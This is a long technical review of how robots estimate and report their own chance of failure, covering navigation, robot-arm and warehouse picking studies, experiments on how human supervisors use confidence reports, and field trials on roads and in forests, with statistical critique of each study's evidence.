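The prior is the probability of failure that the software assumes before the first visit. Suppose the prior is 5% (log odds of −2.94) and the software predicts a 70% probability of failure (log odds of 0.85) from the first image of the stretch. The previous log odds equal the prior log odds, so the two cancel and the new belief is 70%. If a second image also gives 70%, the log odds become 0.85 + 0.85 + 2.94 = 4.64, and the belief rises to 99%.

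The jump is large because a prediction of 70%, against a prior estimate of only 5%, multiplies the odds of failure by about 44. The formula multiplies them by 44 again for the second image, which is correct only if the two images are independent evidence. If both show the same harmless reflection on a wet floor, and the network misclassifies it as a hazard in the same way each time, the second image adds no information and the estimate should stay at 70%. The formula still gives 99%, and a third image of the same reflection raises that to 99.98%.

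The software reduces this risk by averaging its predictions over successive video frames and by accepting a warning only if a separate network finds a specific patch that could be the cause. The formula also treats each trip along a stretch, rather than each frame, as one observation. However, the same reflection may be there on the next trip. A false warning could persist for a long time, because an image in which the network predicts no failure leaves the belief unchanged and the planner will tend to avoid a stretch that it rates as dangerous.

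### Comparison with a planner that counts failures

A simpler planner can estimate the probability of success on each stretch from logs of how often the robot has failed there. *The STRANDS Project* (2016) describes service robots that monitored their own navigation in everyday buildings, tried a list of recovery actions after each failure and logged the results. When something pressed a robot's bumper, for example, the robot asked people nearby for help, and 177 of 325 such recoveries succeeded.

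A serious drawback of estimating a robot's chance of success from repeated trips is the number of trips required. *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL* (2019) estimates the probability of success as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), so 20 successes in 20 attempts give 21/22, or about 95.5%. If a route has about ten stretches, each with that record, the probability of completing it is only about 62%. With 18 successes in 20 attempts on each stretch, it falls to 22%. Those attempts took place in simulation, but a physical robot would have to make every trip and might damage itself on some of them.

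Rabiee and colleagues compared the two kinds of planner on a Clearpath Husky, a larger wheeled robot, in two indoor environments that were not in the training data. One was a maze and the other was a whole floor of a building, where the robot travelled more than 1.5 km.

| | Maze (60 m²) | Building floor (over 400 m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with introspective perception | 11 of 11 | 20 of 20 |
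| Tasks completed by counting failures | 8 of 11 (73%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Catastrophic failures avoided with introspective perception | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Catastrophic failures avoided by counting failures | 3 of 5 | 5 of 9 |

Both trials were small. Eleven successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%, and 20 in a row with a rate as low as 83%. The two trials are more convincing together. If the planners were equally good and the tasks independent, a gap as wide as 31 successes to 24 would arise by chance only about once in 100 comparisons. The tasks were not fully independent, though, because a single bad spot can cause several of them to fail.

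A new building is also the hardest case for a planner that counts failures. After months in the same building, the planner would probably catch up on fixed hazards such as a glossy floor, but it would still have trouble with hazards that move.

A robot can complete a task despite failing to predict a hazard off its route, so a completed task is only indirect evidence that the predictions were right. To test the predictions directly, Rabiee and colleagues sent a simulated car along every stretch of an unfamiliar map 50 times. The software recognised more than 70% of failures of each kind. Most of its errors involved hazards that looked very different from the training examples, which is a general weakness of learned predictors. The robot still completed 97 of 100 tasks in simulation. It could often take another route, and it learned from the failures it did not foresee.

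To test whether the introspective stage was necessary, the researchers also trained a single network on the same simulated data to predict failures directly from whole images. The two methods did about equally well in the environment where both had trained, but the single network had clearly worse precision and recall in a new one. This supports the two-stage design and suggests that testing a failure predictor only in familiar places doesn't show how well it will work elsewhere.

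### Reassessing after a surprise

A robot can also fail when its vision works, for instance when its wheels slip. The method in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* covers more causes of failure because it monitors the robot's progress. Before departure, the software runs an outcome assessment and stores the simulated robot's positions at each moment. During the drive, it compares the real position with the stored ones once a second.

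The comparison produces a number called the surprise index. If the software predicts that the robot will be 2 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the robot is actually at 1 metre, the gap is two standard deviations. Under a bell curve, a gap at least that large in either direction has a probability of 4.6%, so the index is 0.046. The software calculates the index for each of three position coordinates and uses the lowest. If that value is below a set threshold, such as 0.05, the software makes a new forecast.

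For a single reading, a threshold of 0.05 on the index is the same test as a limit of 3.84 on d² in a consistency check. A navigation filter discards a reading that fails this test, whereas event-triggered reassessment accepts the reading and replaces the prediction.

The researchers recorded the average index in three conditions, both in simulation and in live runs of a Jackal robot with sandbags and a cardboard box.

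| | Simulation | Live robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground included in the robot's model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Path unexpectedly blocked | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index fell in the right order on the live robot, but much less than in simulation. If the software had predicted the right spread of positions, the index for one coordinate would average about 0.5. An average near 0.9 means that the real positions varied far less than predicted. In some of the simulations, the researchers set a minimum spread to keep the predictions from being too narrow. A wide predicted spread prevents false alarms but also hides small problems. When the live robot encountered unexpected sandbags, its index still averaged 0.60, well above a threshold of 0.05, although it may have briefly dropped much lower.

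The researchers compared seven thresholds, but only in simulation. With a threshold of 0, the software never updates its first forecast, and with a threshold of 1 it updates almost constantly. As they raised the threshold, forecast errors fell (a correlation of −0.75) and the share of time spent computing rose (0.86). They measured the errors against forecasts that the same software made by simulating the task again at every step. The results therefore show how closely occasional reassessment can match constant reassessment, but not how often a robot with a high score reached its goal.

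In ten demonstration drives on the live robot, the researchers used a single threshold of 0.05 and put a box in the robot's path each time. The robot stopped, the index fell, and the new forecast was "very bad confidence". The supervisor, who was the study's first author, steered around the box and handed back control, and the next forecast was "very good confidence". The demonstration shows that the whole sequence works on real hardware. It can't give a false-alarm rate, because the robot had no software for driving around obstacles and so needed help on every drive.

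*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) reports an earlier simulation in which a robot had to deliver supplies to any one of three places, across ground with craters and sensor-blinding dust. In some trials, the researchers moved the obstacles after the robot had set out. In those trials, a robot that updated its forecast and could change its destination made significantly more deliveries than one that kept to its first choice. Updating the forecast made no difference when the obstacles stayed where they were.

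### Asking a person about unfamiliar places

Every method described so far needs either a simulator or a set of labelled errors. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to do without either. In *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020), the robot starts with no knowledge of where it is competent and asks a person whenever its surroundings look unfamiliar.

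A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes have similar lists. The software finds the closest scene already in its memory and calculates

probability that the place is familiar = exp(−D² / S²)

where D is the distance between the two lists and S is a fixed scale. The researchers set S using a large public collection of pictures of places, so that a typical picture and its closest match score 0.5. At twice that distance, the score drops to about 0.06. When the score is below a threshold, the robot asks a person whether it is doing its job well there, and stores the answer with the scene.

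Burghouts and colleagues demonstrated this with software that looked for people in images a robot had recorded while driving through an office building. In the first corridor, the software asked for feedback, and a person confirmed that it detected people well, since they stood upright in plain view. It applied that answer to other corridors without asking again. In a laboratory room, it asked once more, and the person judged it incompetent there because furniture hid people and many were sitting. It needed no feedback on a second pass along the same route.

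The study gives no accuracy figures, and because it used recorded images, the robot could not act on the answers. The method also relies on familiarity, which doesn't always mean a place is easy. If people in a known corridor sat on the floor, the scene might still match its stored picture, and the software would report that it was competent. An unfamiliar corridor might be just as easy, and asking a person about it would waste their time. A second version of the method lets an expert write rules in advance, such as "the robot is not competent in nature", and applies them to related scenes such as a park. This reduces the number of questions, but only as far as the expert can foresee where the robot will struggle.

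### Robot arms and the shortage of failures

Robot arms repeat short tasks in one place, so researchers can check more predictions. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of success for arms controlled by vision-language-action models. These are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many of these models produce continuous movements without assigning them probabilities, so their output does not directly provide a measure of confidence.

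VLAConf measures how closely the current situation resembles successful demonstrations by estimating how often it occurred in them. During training, the software attaches a random list of +1s and −1s to every moment of every demonstration, and a small network learns to predict the list from the controller's internal data. If a situation occurred only once, the network can memorise its list. If it occurred n times, each with a different random list, the best prediction is the average of those lists, which tends to get closer to zero as n grows. The expected square of each number in that average is 1/n, or 1 for a situation that occurred once and 0.01 for one that occurred 100 times. A large output is therefore a sign that the situation is rare among the successful demonstrations.

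The network also uses the time since the task began, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the lift. The software then fits a two-parameter curve to a small set of successful and failed runs and uses this curve to convert the score into a probability.

Huang and colleagues tested the system on a physical arm in 151 runs. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of runs that succeeded. The last column shows the Brier score a forecaster would get by stating the task's overall success rate before every run, calculated from the success counts.

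| Task | Successes | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Towel folding | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

Calibration was worst on towel folding, where the system scored worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have. On the other two tasks, it scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of the task's actual success rate. That comparison is a little harsh, because nobody knows the exact rate in advance, but the scores give little support to the researchers' conclusion that the confidence signal remains informative on physical runs. The signal may reflect which task is harder, but the scores don't show that it predicts which attempts at a task will fail.

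The system did better in simulation. With the same kind of controller, π0.5, it had a Brier score of 0.068, compared with 0.094 for a constant forecast. Given one failed run and one successful run chosen at random, it assigned the failed run lower confidence 88% of the time. In another simulated test, an expert controller briefly took over in the 10% of runs with the lowest confidence, and success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. With help in 30% of runs, success was only 92.0%. The researchers chose which runs to help from complete recordings of earlier attempts, which a robot would not have mid-task.

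Physical trials also yield too few outcomes to guarantee a monitor's performance. In its real-robot tests, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) had only 12 to 14 successful runs each time it set the alarm threshold. That was usually too few to certify both a minimum share of failures caught early and a maximum false-alarm rate. A monitor that raises no false alarms in 14 successful runs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 19%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 successful runs without a false alarm.

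Failures are hard to collect because each one takes time, and some damage the robot or endanger people. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) suggests using recordings of operator-supervised attempts, simulated failures checked against real observations, and cautious rules for stopping physical trials. A failed run also has only one label for the whole attempt, which doesn't identify the movement that caused the failure.

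Godwin's own experiment ran only in simulation, where 188 of 350 training runs failed. He used the failures to retrain an arm's controller to be less confident in its movements during runs that went on to fail. Before retraining, the controller's confidence was lower in a failed run than in a successful one only 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Afterwards the figure was 74%, but average task success fell from 58% to 55%. That drop could be due to chance, but retraining a controller to assess itself better can change how it moves, so engineers need to measure task performance as well as self-assessment. A simple separate predictor, which left the controller unchanged, reached 64%, and the test was too small to show that retraining was better.

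### Millions of checked picks

*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes Robin, a fleet of robot arms in Amazon's warehouses that lift parcels from a cluttered conveyor belt with eight suction cups and place them on mobile robots. The fleet handled over 200 million parcels during the evaluation, and the system recorded whether each pick succeeded. The arms stand indoors at fixed stations, but they handle objects whose weight and contents the software doesn't know.

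Before each pick, the software predicts the probability that each of many possible grips will work, using measurements such as the parcel's height, the flatness of its surface, and the number and alignment of the suction cups that would touch it. The arm then tries the most promising grip that it can reach without a collision. The software uses these predictions to choose between actions, not to decide whether to stop or call for help.

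Li and colleagues trained the predictor on about 395,000 picks, including extra failures. Failures made up 15% of the training set but about 6% of the test sets, so the predictor will tend to overstate the risk of failure unless corrected. This doesn't affect the choice of grip, because the ranking stays the same, but it would mislead a supervisor who read the output as a probability. The researchers report how well the predictor ranks picks but not how well it is calibrated.

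The predictor gave a successful pick a higher score than a failed one about 76% of the time when the arm gripped parcels near the centre, and 85% of the time when it gripped them at random points. Failures among the random grips were easier to predict because more of them had a visible cause. Many of the failures near the centre came from things the software did not measure, such as worn suction cups.

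The random grips also helped with training, because an arm that always grips parcels near the centre produces no data on grips elsewhere. Replacing about 41,000 of the training examples with picks at random points raised the score on the random test set from 80% to 85%. Performance on central grips stayed about the same.

To test whether the predictions were useful, Amazon compared several methods of choosing parcels by running them at the same time across the fleet. The older rules gave priority to parcels at the top of the pile or with nothing lying on them.

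| How the software ranked parcels | Picks | Failed picks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height in the pile | 1,157,739 | 89,866 | 92.24% |
| Uncovered parcels first, then height | 1,158,353 | 89,378 | 92.28% |
| Uncovered parcels first, then predicted success | 1,156,697 | 83,535 | 92.78% |
| Predicted success alone | 1,160,005 | 72,789 | 93.73% |

With over a million picks in each group, the margin of error on each success rate is about 0.05 percentage points. Ranking by predicted success alone cut the failure rate by about 19% compared with the better of the two older rules. At 5 million picks a day, that would prevent about 72,000 failures daily. Amazon could compare the groups' overall results, so it did not need to know how each rejected grip would have turned out.

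Having many outcomes is not enough to keep a predictor up to date. Li and colleagues report that training on newer data improved performance, and the score on central grips rose from 72.5% to 75.5%. But the newer training set was also much larger, which may explain the gain, and the predictor trained on it did no better than the old one on random grips.

The fleet kept growing, and *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that it had handled over 2 billion parcels by September 2023. A later Amazon paper, *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025), proposes training better predictors on the fleet's continuing picks. More picks alone won't reveal a worn suction cup if the software doesn't measure the cup's condition. Li and colleagues therefore plan to use the predictor to monitor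 the robots as well, since an arm that keeps dropping parcels the predictor rated as easy may need repair.

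## Experiments on how people use a robot's report of its competence

Amazon's robot arms act on their own predictions, but many field robots report to a person, who decides whether to send them, take the controls or call off the mission. An accurate estimate then helps only if it leads to a better decision. A supervisor who takes "good confidence" to mean near-certain success can make a bad decision even when the report is correct. Norton and colleagues divide the exchange between robot and person into stages that engineers can measure separately, including the robot's estimate, how it communicates that estimate, and how the person understands it.

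In online experiments with simulated robots, people made better decisions when they had accurate reports of the robot's competence. But the tasks were short and simple, and people also tended to follow randomly chosen reports.

### Sending the robot or taking the controls

In an experiment first reported in 2019, Israelsen and colleagues recruited 255 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person supervised the driverless doughnut truck on a series of random road maps and authorised or cancelled each delivery. Successful deliveries earned money, cancellations brought a small penalty, and capture by the motorcycle gang brought a large one, which discouraged people from approving every delivery.

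Some supervisors saw one rating of the truck's expected outcome and another of its planning software, while a control group saw neither. Those who saw both ratings completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. The planning rating may have helped them tell whether a problem came from the plan or the road. The 2025 account of the experiment doesn't include the size of the gain.

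The same supervisors reported slightly more trust in the truck's software. Israelsen and colleagues see this small effect as a good sign. The deliveries were difficult, so a large rise might have meant that any official-looking report impressed people. However, a small average rise doesn't show that people trusted the truck more on the maps where that trust was warranted.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gave people more control. Their 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a grid. The map showed only explored areas and obstacles near the robot. At any time, participants could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort the mission. Debris could push the robot off course while it drove itself, and a crater ended the mission.

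Each participant did about eight missions, some with a report and some without. The report was a sentence above the map that gave the robot's confidence of reaching the goal on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The researchers randomly assigned each participant a robot that gave either calculated or random reports and either drove well or made random moves about half the time.

Significantly fewer missions failed with calculated reports than with none. The researchers report a moderate effect, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. But their test statistic of 19.8 from 904 missions gives a V of about 0.15, which is closer to a small effect. The test also treated every mission as independent, although each person contributed several, so the result is less certain than it looks.

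People also aborted more missions when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures were probably aborted missions rather than successes. Aborting was often sensible under the study's bonus rules. Each mission started with 5 points, and participants lost 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Aborting at the start therefore left 2 points, while the expected score from letting the robot drive was 5 points multiplied by its chance of success. Aborting was the better of these two options whenever that chance was below 40%. In a search for survivors, however, aborting the mission would save the robot without finding anyone.

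The calculated reports did not significantly raise people's trust in the robot, although the study's abstract mentions small increases. Good driving raised trust by about one standard deviation, so people judged the robot mainly by its driving. However, in *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) reported increased trust and better performance in an online navigation study.

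Average trust is a poor measure of whether a report works, because a good report should lower trust when the robot is likely to fail. The first study also measured who drove, using

control balance = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the balance is 20/40, or 0.5. With calculated reports, people left significantly more of the driving to the robot when its rating was "good" or "very good" than when it was "bad" or "very bad". This is better evidence than the trust survey that the reports changed what people did.

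Israelsen and colleagues also cite *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* as a participant study with similar findings, but the only supervisor in that study was the paper's first author.

### Following a wrong report and ignoring a right one

Conlon and colleagues found that people tended to follow the robot's report whether or not it was accurate. The random reports used all five ratings equally often, so a robot had a 40% chance of reporting "bad" or "very bad" on an easy map, which could lead someone to abort needlessly. It had the same chance of reporting "good" or "very good" on a dangerous map, which could lead someone to let it drive into a crater.

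This is evidence of over-trust, but the participants had little reason to doubt the reports. The instructions explained what each rating meant, and the practice robot drove well. Nobody told participants that some robots reported at random, and they were unlikely to discover this in a handful of missions. The calculated reports may have misled some people too. The researchers say they computed them from simulations of the robot's normal driving, which would make them too optimistic for a robot that moved at random half the time.

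Repeated false alarms could have the opposite effect and lead people to ignore warnings. Participants in the navigation and delivery experiments didn't face a long series of false alarms, so the results can't show how quickly that would happen. The bonus rules show why ignoring alarms can be reasonable. The table applies them to the invented monitor described earlier, which catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of good missions. It assumes an alarm comes early enough for the supervisor to abort.

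| | Easy terrain | Hard terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Missions that would fail | 20 in 1,000 | 200 in 1,000 |
| Alarms that are real | 27% | 82% |
| Average points for continuing after an alarm | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Points for aborting | 2 | 2 |
| Failures among missions with no alarm | 1 in 467 | 1 in 39 |

On easy terrain, a supervisor who ignores every alarm earns more than one who aborts at every alarm, because aborting earns more only if over 60% of alarms are real. If the robot then moves to hard terrain, ignoring alarms lowers the supervisor's earnings, but the alarm sounds the same.

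The absence of an alarm can mislead people in a similar way. A supervisor whose robot works on easy terrain could check hundreds of missions without an alarm, find no problems, and might reasonably stop checking. On hard terrain, a mission without an alarm is about 12 times as likely to fail, but nothing in the monitor's output would prompt the supervisor to start checking again.

Designers can make an alarm less sensitive, but then it will miss more failures. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment* suggests choosing the setting to suit the mission, with a more sensitive trigger for a Mars rover than for a food-delivery robot in San Francisco. The robot could also report the probability of failure with each alarm. If its estimate accounted for the terrain, the supervisor could tell a 27% risk from an 82% one.

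### A number, a word or a likely failure

*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people with no robotics training use these rates. A robot foundation model is a general-purpose system that can control a robot on many tasks, including some that nobody has tested. The researchers recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each participant considered 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door.

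Before each task, participants saw a picture of the robot and up to four pieces of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, and the success rate and a typical failure from a similar earlier task. Each person saw all 16 combinations, including no information. After rating the robot, they watched a video of a real attempt. The researchers chose a success or a failure at random, with the probability of a success equal to the robot's real success rate on that task.

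| Information | Participants who found it useful | Raised comfort with the robot | Improved predictions of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | 79% | When the rate was high | Yes |
| Success rate on a similar task | 84% | When the rate was high | Not significantly |
| Most likely failure | 63% | No | Not significantly |
| Failure on a similar task | 71% | No | Not significantly |

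People were more willing to have the robot do the task in their home when its reported success rates were higher. The amount of information they received mattered much less, explaining only about 1% of the variation in comfort.

When participants were given an estimated success rate, they predicted the result correctly 61.9% of the time, more often than without one. But the robots' average success rate was about 66%, so predicting success every time would have been slightly more accurate. This comparison puts participants at a disadvantage because the researchers never asked them for a yes-or-no prediction. The researchers counted agreement with a statement of confidence in the robot as a prediction of success, and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure. Some people who chose "neutral" might have predicted success if asked.

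Participants also expressed their highest confidence at success rates too low for some jobs. When they strongly agreed that the robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%, so roughly one attempt in four would fail. That failure rate may be acceptable for a can of soup but not for a vase. Sheidlower and colleagues see a possible mismatch between people's confidence and the robot's real chances, although "strongly agree" doesn't correspond to an exact percentage.

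Naming a likely failure did not make participants more comfortable or significantly improve their predictions. This is unsurprising, because a warning that the robot may pick up the wrong bottle doesn't indicate how often that happens. Such a warning is mainly useful because it lets a person prepare, for example by standing ready to catch a vase. Participants watching recorded videos could not do that, so the experiment did not test this use. They also had to copy the estimated success rate into the questionnaire as an attention check, which probably made that number more prominent.

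Many participants still wanted to know more about failures, including how serious they would be and whether the robot could recover. In a follow-up, 14 people in a university building watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. One worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor. The group rated all four kinds of information as useful. The ratings did not differ significantly, but 14 people are too few to reveal a modest difference.

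Participants disagreed about whether to rely on the robot's estimate or on its record. In their written comments, 31 preferred the record, 30 preferred the estimate, and 19 said that the value of past results depended on how similar the earlier task was. A robot could show both, but it should also show the number of attempts. In one of the study's examples, a robot had succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts at a similar task, or 80%. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

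The researchers took all the estimates in this study from success rates and failures measured in published tests, and presented them as the robot's own forecasts. The study therefore shows how people respond to accurate estimates, but not how they would respond to overconfident ones.

None of these experiments gave one group a number and another group a word for the same estimate, so they can't show which works better. The 2022 navigation study shows that reports in words can change whether the person or the robot drives. It also suggests that people need fewer than five ratings. Across all reports, the significant differences in control were between the two bad ratings and the other three, so people seem to have used the scale mainly to distinguish "bad" from "not bad".

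When a robot reports its competence in words, people also can't see the cut-offs the designer chose. On a scale from −1 to 1, a score of 0.6 was "good" in the navigation study but would be "very good" under the labels proposed for the simulated aircraft. A supervisor who worked with both robots could reasonably think the aircraft was more likely to succeed. With a number, people can set their own limit, and five participants in the foundation-model study described doing so. One felt anything below 70% was unreliable.

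However, a number helps only if people interpret it correctly. The outcome-assessment score can be 0.67 for a mission with an even chance of success, and a supervisor would probably read that as a two-in-three chance. A calibrated success rate avoids this problem. If the robot also reported a likely failure, the supervisor would know what to watch for, although nobody in these studies had the chance to act on such a report.

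### Supervising a robot alongside other work

The online participants only had to watch the robot and answer questions. A field supervisor often has other work, so a report may be most useful when it lets that person safely look away. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes an experiment in which 21 people divided their attention between other tasks and a live ground robot exploring an area. The robot predicted its competence before it set out and updated the prediction as it went.

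The project's page gives no results, so it is not yet evidence that the updates helped. *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration* (Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues, 2025) reports a study from the Mars Desert Research Station, a site in Utah where crews rehearse Mars missions. It may be the same experiment, but the project's page doesn't connect the two.

A fair test of a robot that reports its competence has to measure both the robot's missions and the supervisor's other work. If the robot interrupts its supervisor every few minutes, it may complete more missions while the supervisor's other work suffers. Sending an update only when the forecast changes should cause fewer interruptions, but the supervisor must then be able to trust that silence means the forecast has not changed.

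Trust of that kind develops over many missions. On easy terrain, the invented monitor would raise about one alarm in every 15 missions, so most people who did only four missions would never see one. An operator who oversaw 100 missions in a shift would get about seven alarms, of which about two would be real. The monitor would miss a failure about once every five shifts. After a month of 20 shifts, the operator would have dealt with about 134 alarms and four misses, enough to form habits that can't be seen in a half-hour experiment.

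Professional operators may use reports better than volunteers do, because they are trained, know the robot's usual weaknesses and can check a warning against the video. But they also get tired, and they can lose a robot by making a mistake, whereas volunteers risk only a few bonus points. Norton and colleagues expect experience to affect how well people understand a report, and so how a robot should present it. The volunteer studies can't show whether expertise would outweigh fatigue, because they did not compare trained operators with novices or follow anyone through a full shift.

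Such an experiment would be slow if failures were as rare as they are on easy terrain. Researchers would need about 10,000 missions, or 100 shifts, to observe how operators respond to 20 failures that the monitor missed. They could stage extra failures to save time, but operators who saw a failure every hour would probably check the robot more often than in normal work.

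## Field trials on roads, in forests, in crop fields and underground

In field trials on roads, researchers have predicted trouble from a car's past errors at the same place. In forests and crop fields, they have trained models to predict it from the robot's sensor data, and in tunnels they can calculate it from the shape of a laser scan. Few of these trials recorded enough failures to measure precisely what share of them the predictions missed.

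### Roads: a record of errors at each place

A pedestrian detector can mistake the same roadside bicycle rack for a person every time the car passes. In *Learn from experience*, Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) used such repeated errors to decide where a car should offer to drive itself and where it should leave control to a person. They drove one route in Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months, covering 60 km and recording about 70,000 images. At each place, their software counted every correct detection of a pedestrian as a success and every false or missed detection as an error.

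Suppose the detector had k successes in n observations at a place. The software describes its true success rate there, θ, with a beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability, whose two parameters are 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The designer sets a required success rate, τ, and the software calculates the probability p that the detector falls short of it:

p = probability that θ ≤ τ

The car offers autonomy if

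loss from wrongly offering × p < loss from wrongly refusing × (1 − p)

With 7 successes in 10 observations, the probability p that the car's true success rate is below the required 0.6 is about 30%. If wrongly offering autonomy is as bad as wrongly refusing it, the car offers autonomy whenever p is below 50%, so it does so here. If wrongly offering is three times as bad, the limit drops to 25% and the car refuses. On a first visit, with no observations, p is 60% and the car refuses in both cases. The calculation treats observations as independent, so ten images of the same pedestrian count as ten pieces of evidence.

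The researchers tested two versions. The first uses all earlier observations near the car's position, so it can mark the difficult stretches of a route before the car sets out. The second uses only earlier images that match the current view, so a record made in bright sun has less influence at dusk. This version needs the live image, so it can't plan as far ahead.

Labelling 70,000 images by hand was impractical, so the researchers used pedestrian detections from a laser scanner as the reference. On a separate set with 3,627 hand-labelled pedestrians, scores based on the laser agreed well with scores based on the labels. The laser still missed some pedestrians, and the researchers suspect that a newer detector was penalised for finding them.

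The table gives results for the older of two detectors, with a required success rate of 0.6. The first row and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Rule | Autonomy offered | Offered despite an error | Refused without an error | Error rate when offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always offer | 100% of images | 43% | 0% | 43% |
| All records near the place | 7% | 1% | 51% | 21% |
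| Records with a similar view | 41% | 12% | 28% | 30% |
| Similar view, wrongly offering three times as bad | 24% | 6% | 39% | 26% |

Matching the view let the car offer autonomy six times as often, but the detector made an error in 30% of the images where the car offered it. That is lower than the 43% for the whole route, but not low enough to justify letting go of the wheel. With the newer detector, the error rate fell only from 51% to 43%. An error means at least one false or missed detection in an image, and many such errors would not endanger anyone.

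Gurău and colleagues report that both versions made fewer mistakes than always offering or always refusing autonomy, but this depends on the threshold. At the threshold used in the table, the version that used place alone was wrong in 53% of images, more than the 43% for always offering autonomy. The version that matched the view was wrong in 40%. It also did better than the place-only version at equal levels of autonomy. With autonomy on half the route, it offered autonomy wrongly in 15.9% of images, compared with 18.4% for the place-only version.

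The fallback in this study, handing over to a driver, was never carried out, because the researchers made every decision afterwards on recorded drives. A driver could not have followed the decisions. In one test, the software switched its decision after an average of 1 metre. Gurău and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed up to 15 seconds to resume control, and a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 200 metres in that time. A usable version would have to combine the decisions into long stretches, and so would refuse some good road or accept some bad road.

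### Forests: a drone that moves when its view is poor

A small drone has no driver to hand over to and can't carry many sensors. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) flew one through dense woodland near Pittsburgh, using a single forward camera to judge distance. A computer on the ground built a rough 3D map from the video and chose the best of 78 5-metre flight paths.

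To train a failure predictor, the researchers mounted a pair of stereo cameras beside the single camera and treated the stereo distances as correct. For each image, they calculated the share of flight paths that the single-camera system had correctly labelled as clear or blocked. A neural network learned to predict failures from the image and the recent motion in the video. The researchers applied this method, called introspective perception, to 60,000 images from summer and winter.

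In flight, the predictor gave each image a score from 0 to 1. When the score rose above 0.5, the drone abandoned its plan and moved sideways relative to the camera's line of sight, for three seconds at a time, until the score fell. It did not turn, because distance estimates from a single camera are poor during rotation. The predictor raised alarms for overexposed images, sudden rotation and open ground, which had not appeared in its training data.

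The drone flew about 1,000 metres on average, or 11 minutes at its speed of 1.5 metres a second, before the pilot had to prevent a crash. It did significantly better with the predictor than without it, and the difference was larger among dense trees. A light tether held the drone throughout to satisfy federal rules, although the researchers argue that this did not affect the result.

Turning away may work better than sliding sideways, for example when the sun is in the camera. In *Learning Robust Failure Response for Autonomous Vision Based Flight*, Saxena, Kurtz and Hebert (2017) trained the same type of drone to choose between sliding half a metre left or right and turning 45 degrees left or right. Each manoeuvre took five seconds.

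The researchers collected the training data by carrying the drone through a forest for more than 20 km and performing one of the four manoeuvres at every alarm. This produced only 825 examples, about one every 24 metres. To enlarge the training set, they used several images from each manoeuvre, 7,539 in all. They trained one model on successful recoveries and another on failed ones, each to estimate the probability of each manoeuvre given an image. The drone chose the manoeuvre with the highest ratio of the first model's probability to the second's.

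| | Learned choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery when carried by hand | 69% | 45% |
| Recovery in flight | 66% | 43% |

If a manoeuvre failed, the drone tried another, and after three failures in a row a person stepped in. If the attempts were independent, all three would fail about 4% of the time with the learned choice and 19% with a random one. They probably aren't independent, since the same low sun can spoil all three.

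Saxena and colleagues flew more than 6 km and report an average of over 1,200 metres between interventions, more than twice the distance for an earlier version without failure prediction. But that implies only about five interventions, which is compatible with a true average from about 500 metres to 3.7 km, so the flights can't show that choosing the manoeuvre improved on the 1,000 metres of the earlier study. The comparison between learned and random choices is stronger evidence, because alarms were much more common than interventions.

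Even so, the drone's own predictor raised the alarms, and "recovery" seems to mean only that the alarm stopped, not that anyone confirmed the distances were right again. If alarms were as frequent in flight as on foot, the drone would have raised about 50 for each intervention. Nobody knows how many were false. Saxena (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Corrective Maneuvers for Vision-Based Autonomous Flight*, later had the drone move before any alarm if a manoeuvre seemed likely to improve its view, and tested this in forest flights too.

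More recent drones carry depth cameras, which solve some of these problems but not others. *Rapid Quadrotor Navigation in Diverse Environments using an Onboard Depth Camera* (2024) reports three forest collisions with branches too thin for the sensor to detect. A monitor that checked for glare or blur would not have caught the problem, because the rest of the image was fine. In *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026), a drone that loses its view brakes and briefly retraces its path, which adds about 9 to 14 seconds to a flight. The method still needs testing on physical drones, so it does not yet add to the outdoor evidence.

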